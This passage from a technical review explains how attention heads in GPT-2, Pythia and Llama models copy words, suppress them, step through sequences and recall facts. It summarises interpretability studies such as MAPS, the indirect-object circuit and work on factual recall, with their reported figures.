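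When the head attends only to the source word, 16 of the 19 correlations are 0.71 or higher. Name copying has the highest, at 0.95, and work to location has the lowest, at 0.44. Elhelo and Geva note that some of the low correlations belong to relations that no head implements well. The best head for work to location in this model gets only a tenth of the pairs right, which leaves little variation to predict. In GPT-2 xl, where the best head gets 31 per cent right, the correlation for the same relation is 0.88. But weak heads cannot fully explain the low correlations, since the best head for homophones in Llama-3.1 8B scores 0.08 and the correlation for that relation is 0.85.

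A high correlation means that heads with higher relation scores tend to have higher output scores, not that the two scores are equal. If most heads score close to zero on both, a few high-scoring heads can produce most of the correlation.

Letting the head attend freely makes little difference to the correlations for capitals, comparatives and name copying in Llama-3.1 8B. The difference is larger for compounds and languages, and largest for last letters. The correlations often fall further in the other models, particularly for copying. The correlation for copying falls from 0.88 to 0.45 in Pythia 6.9B, and the correlation for name copying falls from 0.97 to 0.70 in GPT-2 xl. The correlation for capitals falls much less, from 0.95 to 0.91 in Pythia 6.9B and from 0.98 to 0.88 in GPT-2 xl. Elhelo and Geva conclude that some heads switch operation depending on the context. A simpler possibility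 is that the head applies the same operation to a different word, because it attends to "document" instead of "England". They do not report attention weights for these prompts, so the correlations cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The formula for M leaves out the bias, a constant vector that heads in GPT-2 and Pythia add when they compute their values. Because a token's attention weights sum to one, the bias contributes the same amount to the output whichever words the head attends to. It therefore cannot link Chile to Santiago and Egypt to Cairo, but it can raise or lower the scores of the same tokens for every source word and so change which of them reach the top k. The output scores include the bias but the relation scores do not, so comparing them also helps show whether leaving it out matters. In GPT-2 xl, 14 of the 18 correlations are still above 0.9 when the head attends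 only to the source word, which suggests that leaving out the bias does little harm there. Llama-3.1's attention heads have no biases, so the table above cannot show the effect of leaving them out.

Elhelo and Geva report correlations for every model except Phi-2. They repeated the calculation for suppression heads and got similar results for most relations, but it clearly failed for others. In GPT-2 xl, the correlation for suppressing pronouns is 0.92 when the head attends only to the source word and 0.34 when it attends freely. The correlation for suppressing homophones is 0.10 at best, but no head in that model suppresses more than 1 per cent of the homophones.

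All of these prompts are artificial. McDougall and colleagues made a similar comparison on ordinary web text for head 10.7 of GPT-2 small (head 7 of layer 10), which suppresses the words it attends to. From the weights, they found that 84.7 per cent of tokens in the vocabulary would be among the ten tokens the head suppresses most when it attends to them. In MAPS terms, this is a relation score of about 0.85 for the suppression version of copying, with k = 10 and the whole vocabulary as the list. They then collected cases in which the head attended strongly to a word, and in 78.2 per cent of these, that word was among the ten tokens the head's output suppressed most. The weights were a good predictor of the head's behaviour on natural text, but this was one head with an unusually simple function, and the comparison covered only cases where the head attended strongly.

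### Source words of more than one token

MAPS cannot directly score countries whose names take several tokens, but a head that maps single-token countries to their capitals might also map these to theirs when the model runs. To test this, Elhelo and Geva collected new pairs with multi-token source words for 11 relations. They put these words into the "document about" template in GPT-2 xl and the two Pythia models, then checked whether the relation scores from the original single-token lists still predicted the heads' outputs.

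In 53 of the 64 combinations of model, relation and attention condition, the correlation for multi-token words was higher than for single-token words or at most 0.05 lower. In the other 11, it fell by up to 0.13 but stayed at 0.63 or above. For capitals in Pythia 6.9B, the correlation went from 0.95 to 0.93 when the head attended only to the source word, and stayed at 0.89 when the head attended freely. One of the largest drops was for years in GPT-2 xl, from 0.95 to 0.82.

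The figure of 53 includes cases in which the relation score was a poor predictor. For copying in Pythia 6.9B, with the head attending freely, the correlation was 0.34 for single-token words and 0.32 for longer ones. These correlations count as similar, but both are weak.

The results make sense if the early layers collect information about the whole name at its last token, so that a later head receives a vector for the country, not just the last piece of its name. A head's function can then extend to words for which M has no row. The method still can't capture operations that don't consist of pairs of tokens. Elhelo and Geva mention idioms, whose meaning belongs to a whole phrase, and features that depend on a word's position in the text.

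### When a head uses what its weights contain

A head's relation score can differ greatly from its behaviour on a particular prompt. Elhelo and Geva applied MAPS to GPT-2 small to compare the method's results with those of earlier studies, and found name-copying heads that those studies had not reported. One of these, head 8.11, has a relation score of 0.88 for name copying, but its output score on "This is a document about ⟨s⟩" is 0.23. Its output score is 0.92 on a prompt that gives two examples of copying, "John" to "John" and "Donna" to "Donna", and then a new name followed by an arrow.

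Head 8.11 has the same weights and relation score in both cases, but the context changes how much attention it gives to the name. When Elhelo and Geva forced the previously unreported name-copying heads to attend only to the name, relation scores and output scores had a correlation of 0.94, even on the "document about" prompt. The heads can copy names, but whether they do depends on their attention. On the first prompt, 8.11 writes the name in fewer than a quarter of cases. Its weights alone don't reveal this low rate, and someone who had tested the head only on that prompt might have dismissed it as a weak name copier.

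The output score of 0.92 is also slightly higher than the relation score of 0.88. This can happen because the vector at the name in layer 8 contains more than the effective embedding that MAPS uses.

MAPS doesn't use the query-key matrix, which is needed to predict when a head will act. Elhelo and Geva propose extending the method to it in future work. McDougall and colleagues did a similar analysis for head 10.7. For the query, they used a word's unembedding vector, to represent a model about to predict that word. For the keys, they used the effective embeddings of the tokens the head could attend to. For 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary, the highest attention score went to the word being predicted.

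Together, the two matrices explain what head 10.7 writes and when. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of GPT-2 small give "love" a high score as the next word. The head attends back to "love" because the model is about to predict it, and then lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues tested this account by keeping only the part of the head's output that lowers the score of the attended word, and only for the 5 per cent of earlier words that the model predicted most strongly. This reduced version preserved 76.9 per cent of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions over web text. They caution that the calculation from the query-key weights is idealised and does not fully match the head's attention in practice. Because the prediction of "love" comes from earlier layers, a researcher who has both matrices still has to run the model to know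 whether the head will act on a given sentence.

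## Algorithmic relations: copying, first letters and the next year

Copying is the simplest algorithmic relation, because the source and the target are the same word. For "Mary", as for any token s, the relevant entry lies on the diagonal of the head's table of scores:

M(s, s) = e_s W_VO u_s

This entry is high when W_VO turns the embedding of "Mary" into a vector that points in roughly the same direction as the unembedding vector of "Mary".

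GPT-2 embeds and unembeds with the same matrix, and the product of an embedding with itself is usually higher than its product with another token's embedding. If we ignore the first MLP, a W_VO that left every vector unchanged would therefore copy almost any word. Pythia uses separate matrices, so its heads have to convert one set of vectors into another. No head in either model can leave every vector unchanged, because W_VO is the product of two narrow matrices. In GPT-2 small the vectors have 768 dimensions, and a head can pass on at most 64 of them. A head may therefore copy some groups of words well and others badly. This could be one reason why Elhelo and Geva found 71 heads in GPT-2 xl that copy names and only 35 that copy words from their general list. The best name-copying head ranks 92 per cent of names first, while the best score on the general list is 52 per cent.

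### How an induction head chooses what to copy

W_VO makes a head copy, but the query-key matrix determines which token it copies. An induction head copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by two properties, tested on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's score (copying).

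In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head at the second "cat" attends to "sat" and raises its score as the next token. The word "sat" alone doesn't identify it as the right one to attend to, so the induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token to the position after it. The vector at "sat" then records that the preceding word was "cat", and the induction head matches this with the current word. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, so researchers can test it on random sequences.

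The mechanism takes at least two layers because the second head needs the output of the first. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) confirmed this in small models trained on an artificial matching task. A two-layer model formed previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, while single-layer models failed the task.

MAPS can detect only the copying half of an induction head, and researchers disagree about how useful that half is for identifying one. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) relies on prefix matching alone. It cites an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues removed heads in order of copying score, lowest first. Copying ability declined almost linearly from the first removals, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute to it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) searched for the training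 examples that promote induction heads in small Pythia models, and found that a measure based only on prefix matching worked less well than one that included the value and output matrices. The two results are compatible. If many heads copy a little, a copying score cannot single out the induction heads, but an induction head must still copy the right token as well as attend to it.

*From Copying to Composition* (2026) gives further evidence that copying does not depend on a few heads. A Pythia model still reproduced a substantial share of the combinations shown in the prompt after its 16 strongest induction heads were silenced, though its accuracy fell from 66 to 26 per cent in one comparison and from 81 to 56 per cent in another.

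Newer models also have induction heads, and their number depends on the architecture. In ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 heads that put, on average, more than 30% of their attention on the token to copy. Models with a built-in copying component had only four such heads, although they copied better. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a model with multi-head latent attention, a design in which each layer computes its keys and values from one compressed vector per token. Five of the model's 192 heads were induction heads, all in layer 12. The paper hypothesizes, based on this one model, that the shared compression concentrates these heads in one layer.

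An induction head may do little on ordinary text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that the strongest induction head in Google's Gemma-2-2B, head 15.0, scored 0.94 for induction on repeated sequences. On ordinary text, it ranked 203rd of the model's 208 heads on a measure of context-specific activity.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including looser versions that match similar words instead of identical ones, account for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, which covers more than performing a task from examples. They describe their evidence as causal for small models but mainly correlational for large ones.

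### Name movers in one sentence

Heads can copy a name even when it does not follow a repeated word. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences of this type, the model scored the correct name higher than the other 99.3 per cent of the time.

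To find the heads that write the answer, Wang and colleagues took one head at a time and replaced its direct contribution to the final scores with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names. Doing this to head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced Mary's lead over John. They called these heads the name movers. Doing it to 10.7 or 11.10 increased the lead, so these two heads, the negative name movers, normally reduce the correct answer's lead.

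Working backwards from the name movers, they arrived at a circuit of 26 heads. Its main steps are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has already occurred.
2. Induction heads produce a similar signal by another route. Previous-token heads have copied information about the first "John" to the next word, "went", and the induction heads at the second "John" attend to "went".
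3. At the final "to", a group called S-inhibition heads attends to the second "John" and passes the signal to the queries of the name movers, which reduces their attention to both occurrences of "John".
4. The name movers, also at "to", attend mainly to "Mary" and copy her name.

The induction heads help here because later heads use their output as a sign of repetition, not because they predict "went" after the second "John", as they usually would. The name movers' value-output matrices would copy "John" just as readily if the heads attended to it, so these matrices do not determine which name is correct.

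Wang and colleagues confirmed this with a test much like the relation score. They took the vector at each name after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's value-output matrix and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. All three name movers passed for more than 95 per cent of names, compared with less than 20 per cent for the average head. When they reversed the sign of the matrix, the negative name movers passed for 98 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the average head.

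MAPS identifies all three name movers in GPT-2 small as name-copying heads and both negative name movers as heads that suppress names. It also finds 21 other name-copying heads, so 24 of the model's 144 heads copy names by this measure. The total of 25 given earlier comes from Elhelo and Geva's main text, which does not break it down. Wang and colleagues had already labelled six of the 21 additional heads as backups, because they copy the name to the output only after someone disables the regular name movers. MAPS did not detect one backup name mover and one backup negative name mover that Wang and colleagues had listed.

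Wang and colleagues looked for heads that affect one task, so they could overlook a head that copies names but attends to something else in that task's sentences. MAPS does not take attention into account, and its 15 per cent threshold also includes heads that copy much more weakly than the three name movers.

### Why a head would suppress the right answer

McDougall and colleagues explained the negative name movers through the behaviour of head 10.7 described above, which lowers the score of an earlier word when the model is about to repeat it. In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers predict "Mary", which triggers this reduction, but the reduction is too small to change the model's answer.

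The same behaviour is more useful when the earlier prediction is wrong. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the head suppresses a second "Adobe" and so favours "passwords". To see how typical such cases are, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5 per cent of predictions that the head affected most, which account for half of its benefit to the model. In 80 per cent of the sample, three conditions held:

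- A word from earlier in the text was among the model's ten leading predictions before the head acted.
- That word was one of the two that the head attended to most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most.

To arrive at the 76.9 per cent for their reduced version of the head, they measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones with the reduced head, and how far they moved when the head's average output replaced its direct effect. The distance D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

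share explained = 1 − D(reduced head) / D(averaged head)

A score of 100 per cent would mean that the reduced head left the predictions unchanged. Restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1 per cent, and restricting only which words it draws on gave 95.2 per cent. Most of the unexplained effect therefore lies in what the head writes. The explanation works better where the head matters most, with a score of 88.1 per cent on the 1 per cent of predictions that worsened most when the head's effect was averaged.

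McDougall and colleagues offer three theories of why such heads form. The head may correct overconfidence, since removing its direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. It may instead counteract crude copying by earlier heads. Or it may offset a side effect of using one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, which tends to make a model predict the current token again. This last theory cannot be the whole explanation, because they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices. MAPS finds heads that suppress names in all six models it covers, including three in Llama-3.1 8B and eight in the 70B model. MAPS cannot show whether the attention of these heads responds to earlier predictions, as that of head 10.7 does.

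Copy suppression also makes copying heads harder to study, because when researchers disable the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress, which partly makes up for the loss. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative heads account for 39 per cent of the compensation they measured in later heads.

### Successor heads

Gould and colleagues looked for successor heads, which turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They tested heads on numbers up to 200, number words, ordinals such as "first", days, months, abbreviated days and months, and letters of the alphabet. They found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, but GPT-2 Large has none that meets the definition. In Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0 scores eight times as high as the next best head.

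A single head can handle both "Monday" and "7" if the model represents positions in different sequences in a similar way. Gould and colleagues looked for this shared structure by applying a sparse autoencoder to the output of the first MLP. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks vectors into a few recurring components. They found ten components that correspond to the last digit of a number. The component for 2 is present in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "second", "twelve" and "February".

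To test these components, they subtracted the one for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and added the one for 7. The head then favoured "eighth", as it would for "seventh". Edits that raised the digit worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53 per cent for months. Edits that lowered it often failed, because the head generally favours later items. For example, changing "35" towards 33 raised the score of "43", when the correct successor was "34". The edits did not work at all for days or letters, so the ten components explain only part of what the head does.

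Gould and colleagues also checked whether Pythia-1.4B uses the head on real text, using 128 passages from the Pile, Pythia's training data. Succession accounted for 38 per cent of the head's reduction in prediction error. The rest came from copying, acronyms, predicting a later item that was not the next one, and cases they could not classify. In a separate test on 64 numbered lists, the head contributed more to the correct next number than any other head did in every list. This is good evidence that the model relies on the head for counting, but it comes from one head in one model.

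Elhelo and Geva's year relation uses pairs such as (1728, 1729), which are outside the number range in that study. They found 14 to 47 heads for this relation in each of the four models they could test. The best heads in GPT-2 xl and the two Pythia models get 95 to 100 per cent of the pairs right.

The 47 heads in GPT-2 xl are probably not all successor heads. MAPS only requires the correct year to be among the ten highest-scoring tokens, so a head that promotes any nearby year could pass. Head 15.3 of Pythia 6.9B, which links historical figures to years (1800 for "Napoleon", years around 1940 for "Roosevelt"), shows how this might happen. Its top five tokens for "1861" are 1861, 1863, 1860, 1864 and 1870. If 1862 were among the next five, the pair would count as a hit, even though the head does not map each year to the next.

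### First and last letters

A model receives "bend" as one token and has no direct access to its letters, so a head that maps it to "b" depends on spelling information that the model has learned to store in the token's vector. The best first-letter head gets 95 per cent of the list right in Llama-3.1 70B, 89 per cent in Llama-3.1 8B and only 32 per cent in GPT-2 xl.

The best first-letter heads in Llama-3.1 must be responding to how words begin, rather than promoting single letters after every word. A head that promoted single letters regardless of spelling could score well on first letters, because there are only 26 letters and k is 25. But it would also score highly on last letters, and no head gets more than 16 per cent of those right in the 70B model or 27 per cent in the 8B model.

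Last-letter heads are rare, with at most two in any model and none in GPT-2 xl. They may be rarer than first-letter heads because ordinary text seldom requires the last letter of a word, while first letters are useful for acronyms. Neither study tested this explanation. The successor head in Pythia-1.4B also helps with acronyms, for example by promoting "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (".

### Why Llama-3.1 has few copying heads

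The table gives the number of heads that pass the 15 per cent threshold for each algorithmic relation, not counting suppression heads.

| Model | All heads | Name copying | Copying | First letter | Last letter | Next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 1,200 | 71 | 35 | 4 | 0 | 47 |
| Phi-2 | 1,024 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 27 | 11 | 13 | 2 | 14 |
| Pythia 12B | 1,440 | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 | 22 |
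| Llama-3.1 8B | 1,024 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 2 | – |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 5,120 | 14 | 1 | 19 | 2 | – |

Pythia 6.9B has 27 heads that copy names and Llama-3.1 8B has only three, though both models have the same number of heads in total. The 70B Llama model has 14, about the same share of its heads as in the 8B model.

The strict cut-off for copying may not explain this, even though Llama-3.1's larger vocabulary has more tokens for the same word. Elhelo and Geva allow for some of these variants, with k set to three for Llama-3.1 and one for the other models. For their five example words, they list an average of 10.8 tokens in Llama-3.1 and 4.4 in GPT-2. So Llama-3.1 has about two and a half times as many variants per word, and its cut-off is three times as generous. Five words are too few to settle the matter, but there is no sign in them that the test is harder for Llama-3.1.

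Llama-3.1 8B also has low counts where the cut-off is looser. With k at 25, five of its heads map countries to capitals, while Pythia 6.9B has 26 such heads with k at 10. The strict k for copying can't explain that difference. The larger vocabulary doesn't reduce every count either, since Llama-3.1 8B has slightly more first-letter heads than Pythia 6.9B.

Part of the answer may be that copying in Llama-3.1 is spread over many heads that each fall short of the threshold. The highest score for general copying is 18 per cent in the 8B model and 22 per cent in the 70B model, compared with 42 to 53 per cent in GPT-2 xl and the Pythia models. Yet the 8B model copies every word correctly when given examples. It loses nearly all of this ability when Elhelo and Geva remove the 150 heads with the highest copying scores, only two of which pass the threshold. By contrast, only a few heads copy names,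 but they do it well. The best scores 71 per cent in the 8B model and 83 per cent in the 70B model.

GPT-2 xl's high counts may be partly due to its use of one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, which makes copying easier for a head to implement, as described above. The model also has the largest share of name-copying heads, at 6 per cent. The shared matrix would not explain why Llama-3.1 falls so far below Pythia, since both use separate matrices. Recounting the heads at several values of k would show how much of the gap depends on the cut-off, but Elhelo and Geva report counts for only one setting per model.

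## Factual relations: capitals, languages and companies

A copying head needs only the word it attends to, but getting from "Chile" to "Santiago" takes a fact the model learned in training. Researchers have mostly looked for such facts in the MLP layers. Meng and colleagues, for instance, changed a model's answers about a subject by editing the weights of an MLP layer. If the MLPs contain the facts, it isn't obvious what a capital head contributes. It might store the link between Chile and Santiago, or it might only pick out and pass on something that earlier layers added to the vector at "Chile".

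### From the subject to the answer in three steps

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 xl and GPT-J recall facts. They used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple", and for each model kept about 1,200 that it completed correctly. They divided recall into three steps and tested each one by disabling part of the computation.

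The first step is enrichment, in which the model adds information about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues projected this vector onto the vocabulary, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens and counted how many appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. The share approaches 50 per cent in the upper layers. In GPT-2 xl, it is 4.1 per cent for the average of the subject's token embeddings, before any layer has run.

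To find out where the information comes from, they set the MLP outputs at this position to zero in ten consecutive layers. Doing this in the early layers reduced the share of related tokens by about 88 per cent. Removing the attention outputs instead reduced it by less than 30 per cent. Early MLPs therefore supply most of the related words, although "related" covers loose associations as well as facts. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

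In the second step, information about the relation reaches the last position. Geva and colleagues tested this by stopping the last position from attending to certain words over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 xl and five in GPT-J. Blocking the words outside the subject, such as "is owned by", lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 per cent. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60 per cent, and had the most effect in later layers. Part of the 60 per cent is unrelated to facts, because these models depend heavily on the first token of any text, and the subject often comes first. When the last position could still attend to the first token, the largest fall was 40 per cent. The order of the two effects did not change, and Agarwal found the same order in four other models in patching experiments from 2026.

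The third step is extraction, in which attention heads at the last position take the answer from the subject's vector. At each layer, Geva and colleagues projected the combined output of the attention heads onto the vocabulary and checked whether the top token was the model's eventual answer. It was in at least one layer for 68.2 per cent of prompts in GPT-2 xl and 76.7 per cent in GPT-J. The same test on the MLP outputs found the answer for only 31.3 and 41 per cent of prompts, respectively. When the last position could not attend to the subject, the rate for attention in GPT-2 xl fell to 30.2 per cent.

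The heads do more here than copy the top-ranked word from the subject's vector. When attention produced the answer, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, and the heads moved it to first place.

### Facts in the weights of heads

Geva and colleagues then looked for these facts in the heads' weights. They multiplied the embedding of each subject token by a head's value-output matrix, projected the result onto the vocabulary and checked whether the answer was among the top ten tokens. It was, for at least one head, in 30.2 per cent of the cases where attention produced the answer in GPT-2 xl and 39.3 per cent of those in GPT-J. In GPT-2 xl these mappings were spread over 150 of the 1,200 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

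The test is lenient, since one head and one token of the subject's name are enough to pass, and Geva and colleagues give no chance rate for it. If they searched only the 25 heads in the layer that produced the answer, random top-ten lists would contain the answer about 0.5 per cent of the time for each token. If they searched all 1,200 heads, the chance rate would be about 21 per cent for each token, and the 30.2 per cent result would be much less impressive. Their description does not make clear which heads they searched.

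The examples also vary in how much they resemble stored facts. One head maps "iPod" to "Apple", which is a fact about a product. Another maps the token "van" in the name of the theologian Philippus van Limborch to "Amsterdam", and would presumably do the same for anyone with a Dutch surname. A third maps "Sven" to "Swedish" and "Hiro" to "Japanese". A head that relies on names in this way can help produce a correct answer about a person without containing any information about that person.

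### Heads that respond to the subject, the relation or both

Geva and colleagues describe extraction as selective, because the last position already contains the relation when it attends to the subject. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found that the model relies less on selection and more on adding up heads' contributions. They studied 106 prompts covering ten relations, mainly in Pythia 2.8B, and traced each head's contribution to words in the prompt.

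A head's output is a sum with one term for each word it attends to, so projecting each term separately shows how much of the score for "Italy" comes from the subject and how much from the words that express the relation. Chughtai and colleagues called a head a subject head if the subject's share was on average more than ten times the relation's share, and a relation head, in their own sense of the term, if the reverse was true. They called heads in between mixed heads, and acknowledged that the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

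The prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" shows how the contributions combine. Head 22 of layer 23 is a mixed head, and it adds the following to the scores of two tokens:

| Token | From "The Colosseum" | From "is in the country of" | Head's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.960 | 0.304 | 1.257 |
| Rome | 0.722 | 0.220 | 0.938 |

The sum of the two parts differs slightly from the total, presumably because the head also attends slightly to "Fact:". Most of the score for "Italy" comes from the subject, but the subject also strongly supports "Rome", which would be the right answer to a different question.

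Other components of the model draw mainly on either the subject or the relation. Subject head 17.2, applied to the vector for the Colosseum, promotes "Italy", "Rome" and "Roman". The heads that attend to "country of" and the MLPs at the last position promote many countries without favoring the right one. "Italy" ranks first in the model's final ranking. Among the alternatives that Chughtai and colleagues checked, Albania ranks second, Rome third, Egypt 14th and Greece 16th. Italy ranks first because it gets support from both the subject and the relation, while Rome gets support from the subject and Albania from the relation.

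Subject heads respond even when the question is about something else. For example, one still raises the score of "basketball" on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Another head, which usually extracts countries, turns the vector for Michael Jordan into "Jordan" and "Nile". Such errors do little harm as long as the other contributions outweigh them.

Across all the prompts, subject heads supplied 18 per cent of the correct answer's score, heads reading the relation 24 per cent, mixed heads 27 per cent and MLPs 30 per cent. These figures exclude several components that lowered the score. For capitals, the contributions common to all subjects mattered most. Removing the direct contribution of the heads that read "has the capital city of" raised the prediction error by 206 per cent, and removing that of the MLPs raised it by 223 per cent. Removing the subject heads raised it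 by only 67 per cent, but they are still needed because the other two groups make cities likely without, by themselves, favouring Berlin over London.

### A linear formula for the whole computation

A value-output matrix transforms vectors in a simple way: it multiplies them by fixed numbers and adds up the results. Hernandez and colleagues asked whether everything a model does between reading a subject and producing its attribute could be reduced to an operation of this kind. They took the vector s at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and the final vector at the last position, from which the model predicts the answer. The function F that leads from one to the other includes all the heads and MLPs in the layers between them. They approximated it as

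F(s) ≈ βWs + b

W is a matrix and b is a constant vector. To estimate W for a relation such as "plays the instrument", they ran the model on eight examples and calculated the Jacobian for each. The Jacobian is a table of how much each entry of the output changes when an entry of the input changes slightly. They averaged the eight Jacobians to get W and obtained b from the same examples. W tends to underestimate how much the output changes, so they correct for this with a scaling factor β, which is 2.25 for GPT-J in their editing experiments.

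They then applied the formula to new subjects and checked whether its top token matched the model's own prediction. For 48 per cent of the 47 relations, it matched the model's prediction for most subjects. It failed almost completely on others. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its predictions for more than 6 per cent of them. Results were worst for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly in a single layer.

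They also ran the formula backwards. To make the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis, they calculated what change to his vector should produce the new answer, made that change and let the model continue. The edits generally worked for the relations where the formula predicted the model's answers well, with a correlation of 0.84. The formula therefore captures something the model uses, not just a pattern present in its vectors.

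Elhelo and Geva cite this work as showing that linear functions approximate the relation operations of attention heads, but the experiment did not measure heads. Once the attention weights are fixed, a head's value-output operation is exactly linear and needs no approximation. W combines the effects of every route from the subject to the answer, including routes that pass through several heads and MLPs. The constant b can include contributions that are the same for all subjects, such as those of heads that attend to "country of". A model could therefore follow the formula closely without any single head mapping countries to capitals. A head could also help produce a chief executive's name even if the computation as a whole isn't linear.

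### How many heads pass for each relation

MAPS measures individual heads. The table shows how many heads pass the 15 per cent threshold for each knowledge relation, with the best head's relation score in brackets. Elhelo and Geva do not report the best scores for Phi-2.

| Model | Capital | Language | Superclass | Company | Workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 60 (0.98) | 50 (0.75) | 17 (0.43) | 24 (0.65) | 10 (0.31) |
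| Phi-2 | 17 | 23 | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 26 (0.97) | 24 (0.84) | 11 (0.72) | – | 6 (0.29) |
| Pythia 12B | 31 (0.97) | 30 (0.86) | 19 (0.74) | – | 8 (0.29) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 5 (0.49) | 5 (0.31) | 0 (0.15) | 1 (0.18) | 0 (0.10) |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 26 (0.87) | 28 (0.67) | 13 (0.52) | 3 (0.36) | 5 (0.31) |

Capitals and languages have the most heads in every model. GPT-2 xl has 60 capital heads, 5 per cent of its total. The smaller Llama model has 5 and the larger has 26, about 0.5 per cent of all heads in each case. The larger model's best capital head covers 87 per cent of the list, compared with 49 per cent for the smaller model's best.

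Few heads link occupations to workplaces, and the best of them get less than a third of the pairs right. The list may be as much a reason for this as the models. Chile has only one capital, but a chef works in a restaurant as well as a kitchen, and only "kitchen" is counted as correct. The low scores for linking products to companies are harder to explain, because each product on the list has one maker. The 70B model has only three heads for this relation, and the best of them scores 36 per cent. Hernandez and colleagues also had difficulty with company names as answers, though they used a different method and different models.

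Some heads do the opposite. In GPT-2 xl, 19 heads suppress the capital of the country they attend to, and 26 suppress its language.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick had earlier identified the heads that GPT-2 medium uses to find a country's capital by observing the model as it ran. Elhelo and Geva report that MAPS recovered all of these heads from the weights, along with 15 others. This is good evidence that MAPS rarely misses a capital head that the model uses. It doesn't show that the other 15 are active when the model answers a question about capitals, since MAPS ignores attention.

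Passing the test also doesn't mean that a head specialises in capitals. Geva and colleagues looked at the strongest mappings of seven heads in GPT-2 xl that often produced the answer. One of them, head 43.25, links "Finland" with "Finnish" and "Chicago" with "Illinois", in both directions. The head seems to promote words connected with the same place. With ten chances per country, a head like this could pass the test for both capitals and languages, and many heads do pass it for more than one relation.

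### Storing a fact or reading it out

Suppose a head attends to "Chile" and writes "Santiago". If the head stores the fact, the vector at "Chile" only has to identify the country, and the value-output matrix supplies the link to its capital. If the head reads the fact out, earlier layers have already added information specific to Santiago to that vector, and the matrix selects this information and converts it into a higher score for "Santiago".

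MAPS cannot separate these possibilities when it passes the source word through the first MLP, because that is one of the early MLPs that, according to Geva and colleagues, enrich the subject. A score of 0.98 for capitals in GPT-2 xl therefore measures the first MLP and the head together. If the MLP adds information about Santiago to the vector for Chile, the head scores well even though it only passes that information on.

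Results from raw embeddings are more informative. Elhelo and Geva left out the first MLP for Llama-3.1 70B and still found 26 capital heads, the best of which gets 87 per cent of the list right. Geva and colleagues used raw embeddings throughout, and one head in GPT-2 xl maps "Korea" to "Seoul". Lv and colleagues obtained some capitals from head L9H8 of GPT-2 small when they gave it only the country's embedding. So some heads can produce the capital without an MLP, at least for well-known countries.

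This does not prove that the heads store the facts, because part of the link may be in the embeddings. In the old word-analogy tests, capitals could be found by simple arithmetic on word vectors, without attention heads. The vectors for "Chile" and "Santiago" may share a component that identifies the country. If so, the head would only need a general rule for turning country words into city words. Random matrices almost never pass the MAPS test, so the trained weights must contribute something, but it could be either this rule or a list of separate pairs.

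The size of a head doesn't show whether it has learned a rule or stores each pair separately, either. A head in GPT-2 xl can pass on 64 dimensions, and the list for that model has 43 countries. A matrix of this size can send 43 independent vectors to any 43 targets, so it could store every pair separately. It could not do this exactly for the 197 capitals in Todd and colleagues' list, although an approximate version might still put many of them in the top ten. Testing the head on a longer list, or on countries that played no part in forming its weights, would give better evidence of whether it has learned a rule.

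Other experiments suggest that heads depend on what earlier layers have added. When Geva and colleagues gave the later attention layers of GPT-2 xl the subject's vectors from an early layer, the share of prompts for which attention produced the answer fell by up to 50 per cent. Hernandez and colleagues' linear formula also worked much less well on the subject's embedding than on its vector in a middle layer.

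Both results have a second explanation. Many subjects in these experiments have names that span several tokens, such as "Miles Davis", and early layers have to combine these tokens whether or not they also add facts. The first layer alone accounts for much of the recovery in Geva and colleagues' experiment. This fits the enrichment account but could equally reflect a change in how the vector encodes the word. MAPS avoids the problem of long names by using countries whose names are single tokens, for which raw embeddings sometimes suffice.

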